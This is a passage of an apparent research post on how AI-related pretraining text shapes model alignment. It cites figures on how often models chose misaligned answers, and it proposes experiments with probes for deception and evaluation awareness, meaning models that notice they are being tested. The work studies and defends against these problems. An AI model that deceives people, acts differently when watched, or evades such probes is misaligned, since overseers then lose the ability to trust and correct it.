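The last model also did well on questions about scenarios the added text didn't cover, choosing misaligned answers 6 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the unfiltered model. So a small amount of text about AI can have a large effect on behaviour. But these figures measure only the models' answers, not whether the models represented concepts such as deception or shutdown more linearly or whether a probe could read those concepts more easily.

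No study has yet linked the frequency of such a safety concept in training data to how well its probes or steering vectors work. The models from *Alignment Pretraining* would be a good place to start because they are public and differ mainly in how much text about AI they were trained on. A researcher could build the same deception and evaluation-awareness probes for all four models and compare them on prompts that separate format from purpose.

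A stronger experiment would vary the amount of training text about models that notice tests while keeping the total amount of text fixed. Each model might not need to be trained from scratch, since Tice and colleagues still saw most of the change in behaviour when they added their text only in the last tenth of training. The researcher would need to report how many cases each probe detects at a very low false-alarm rate, since raising AUC from 0.7 to 0.8 would make little difference when only one case in 10,000 is a real one.
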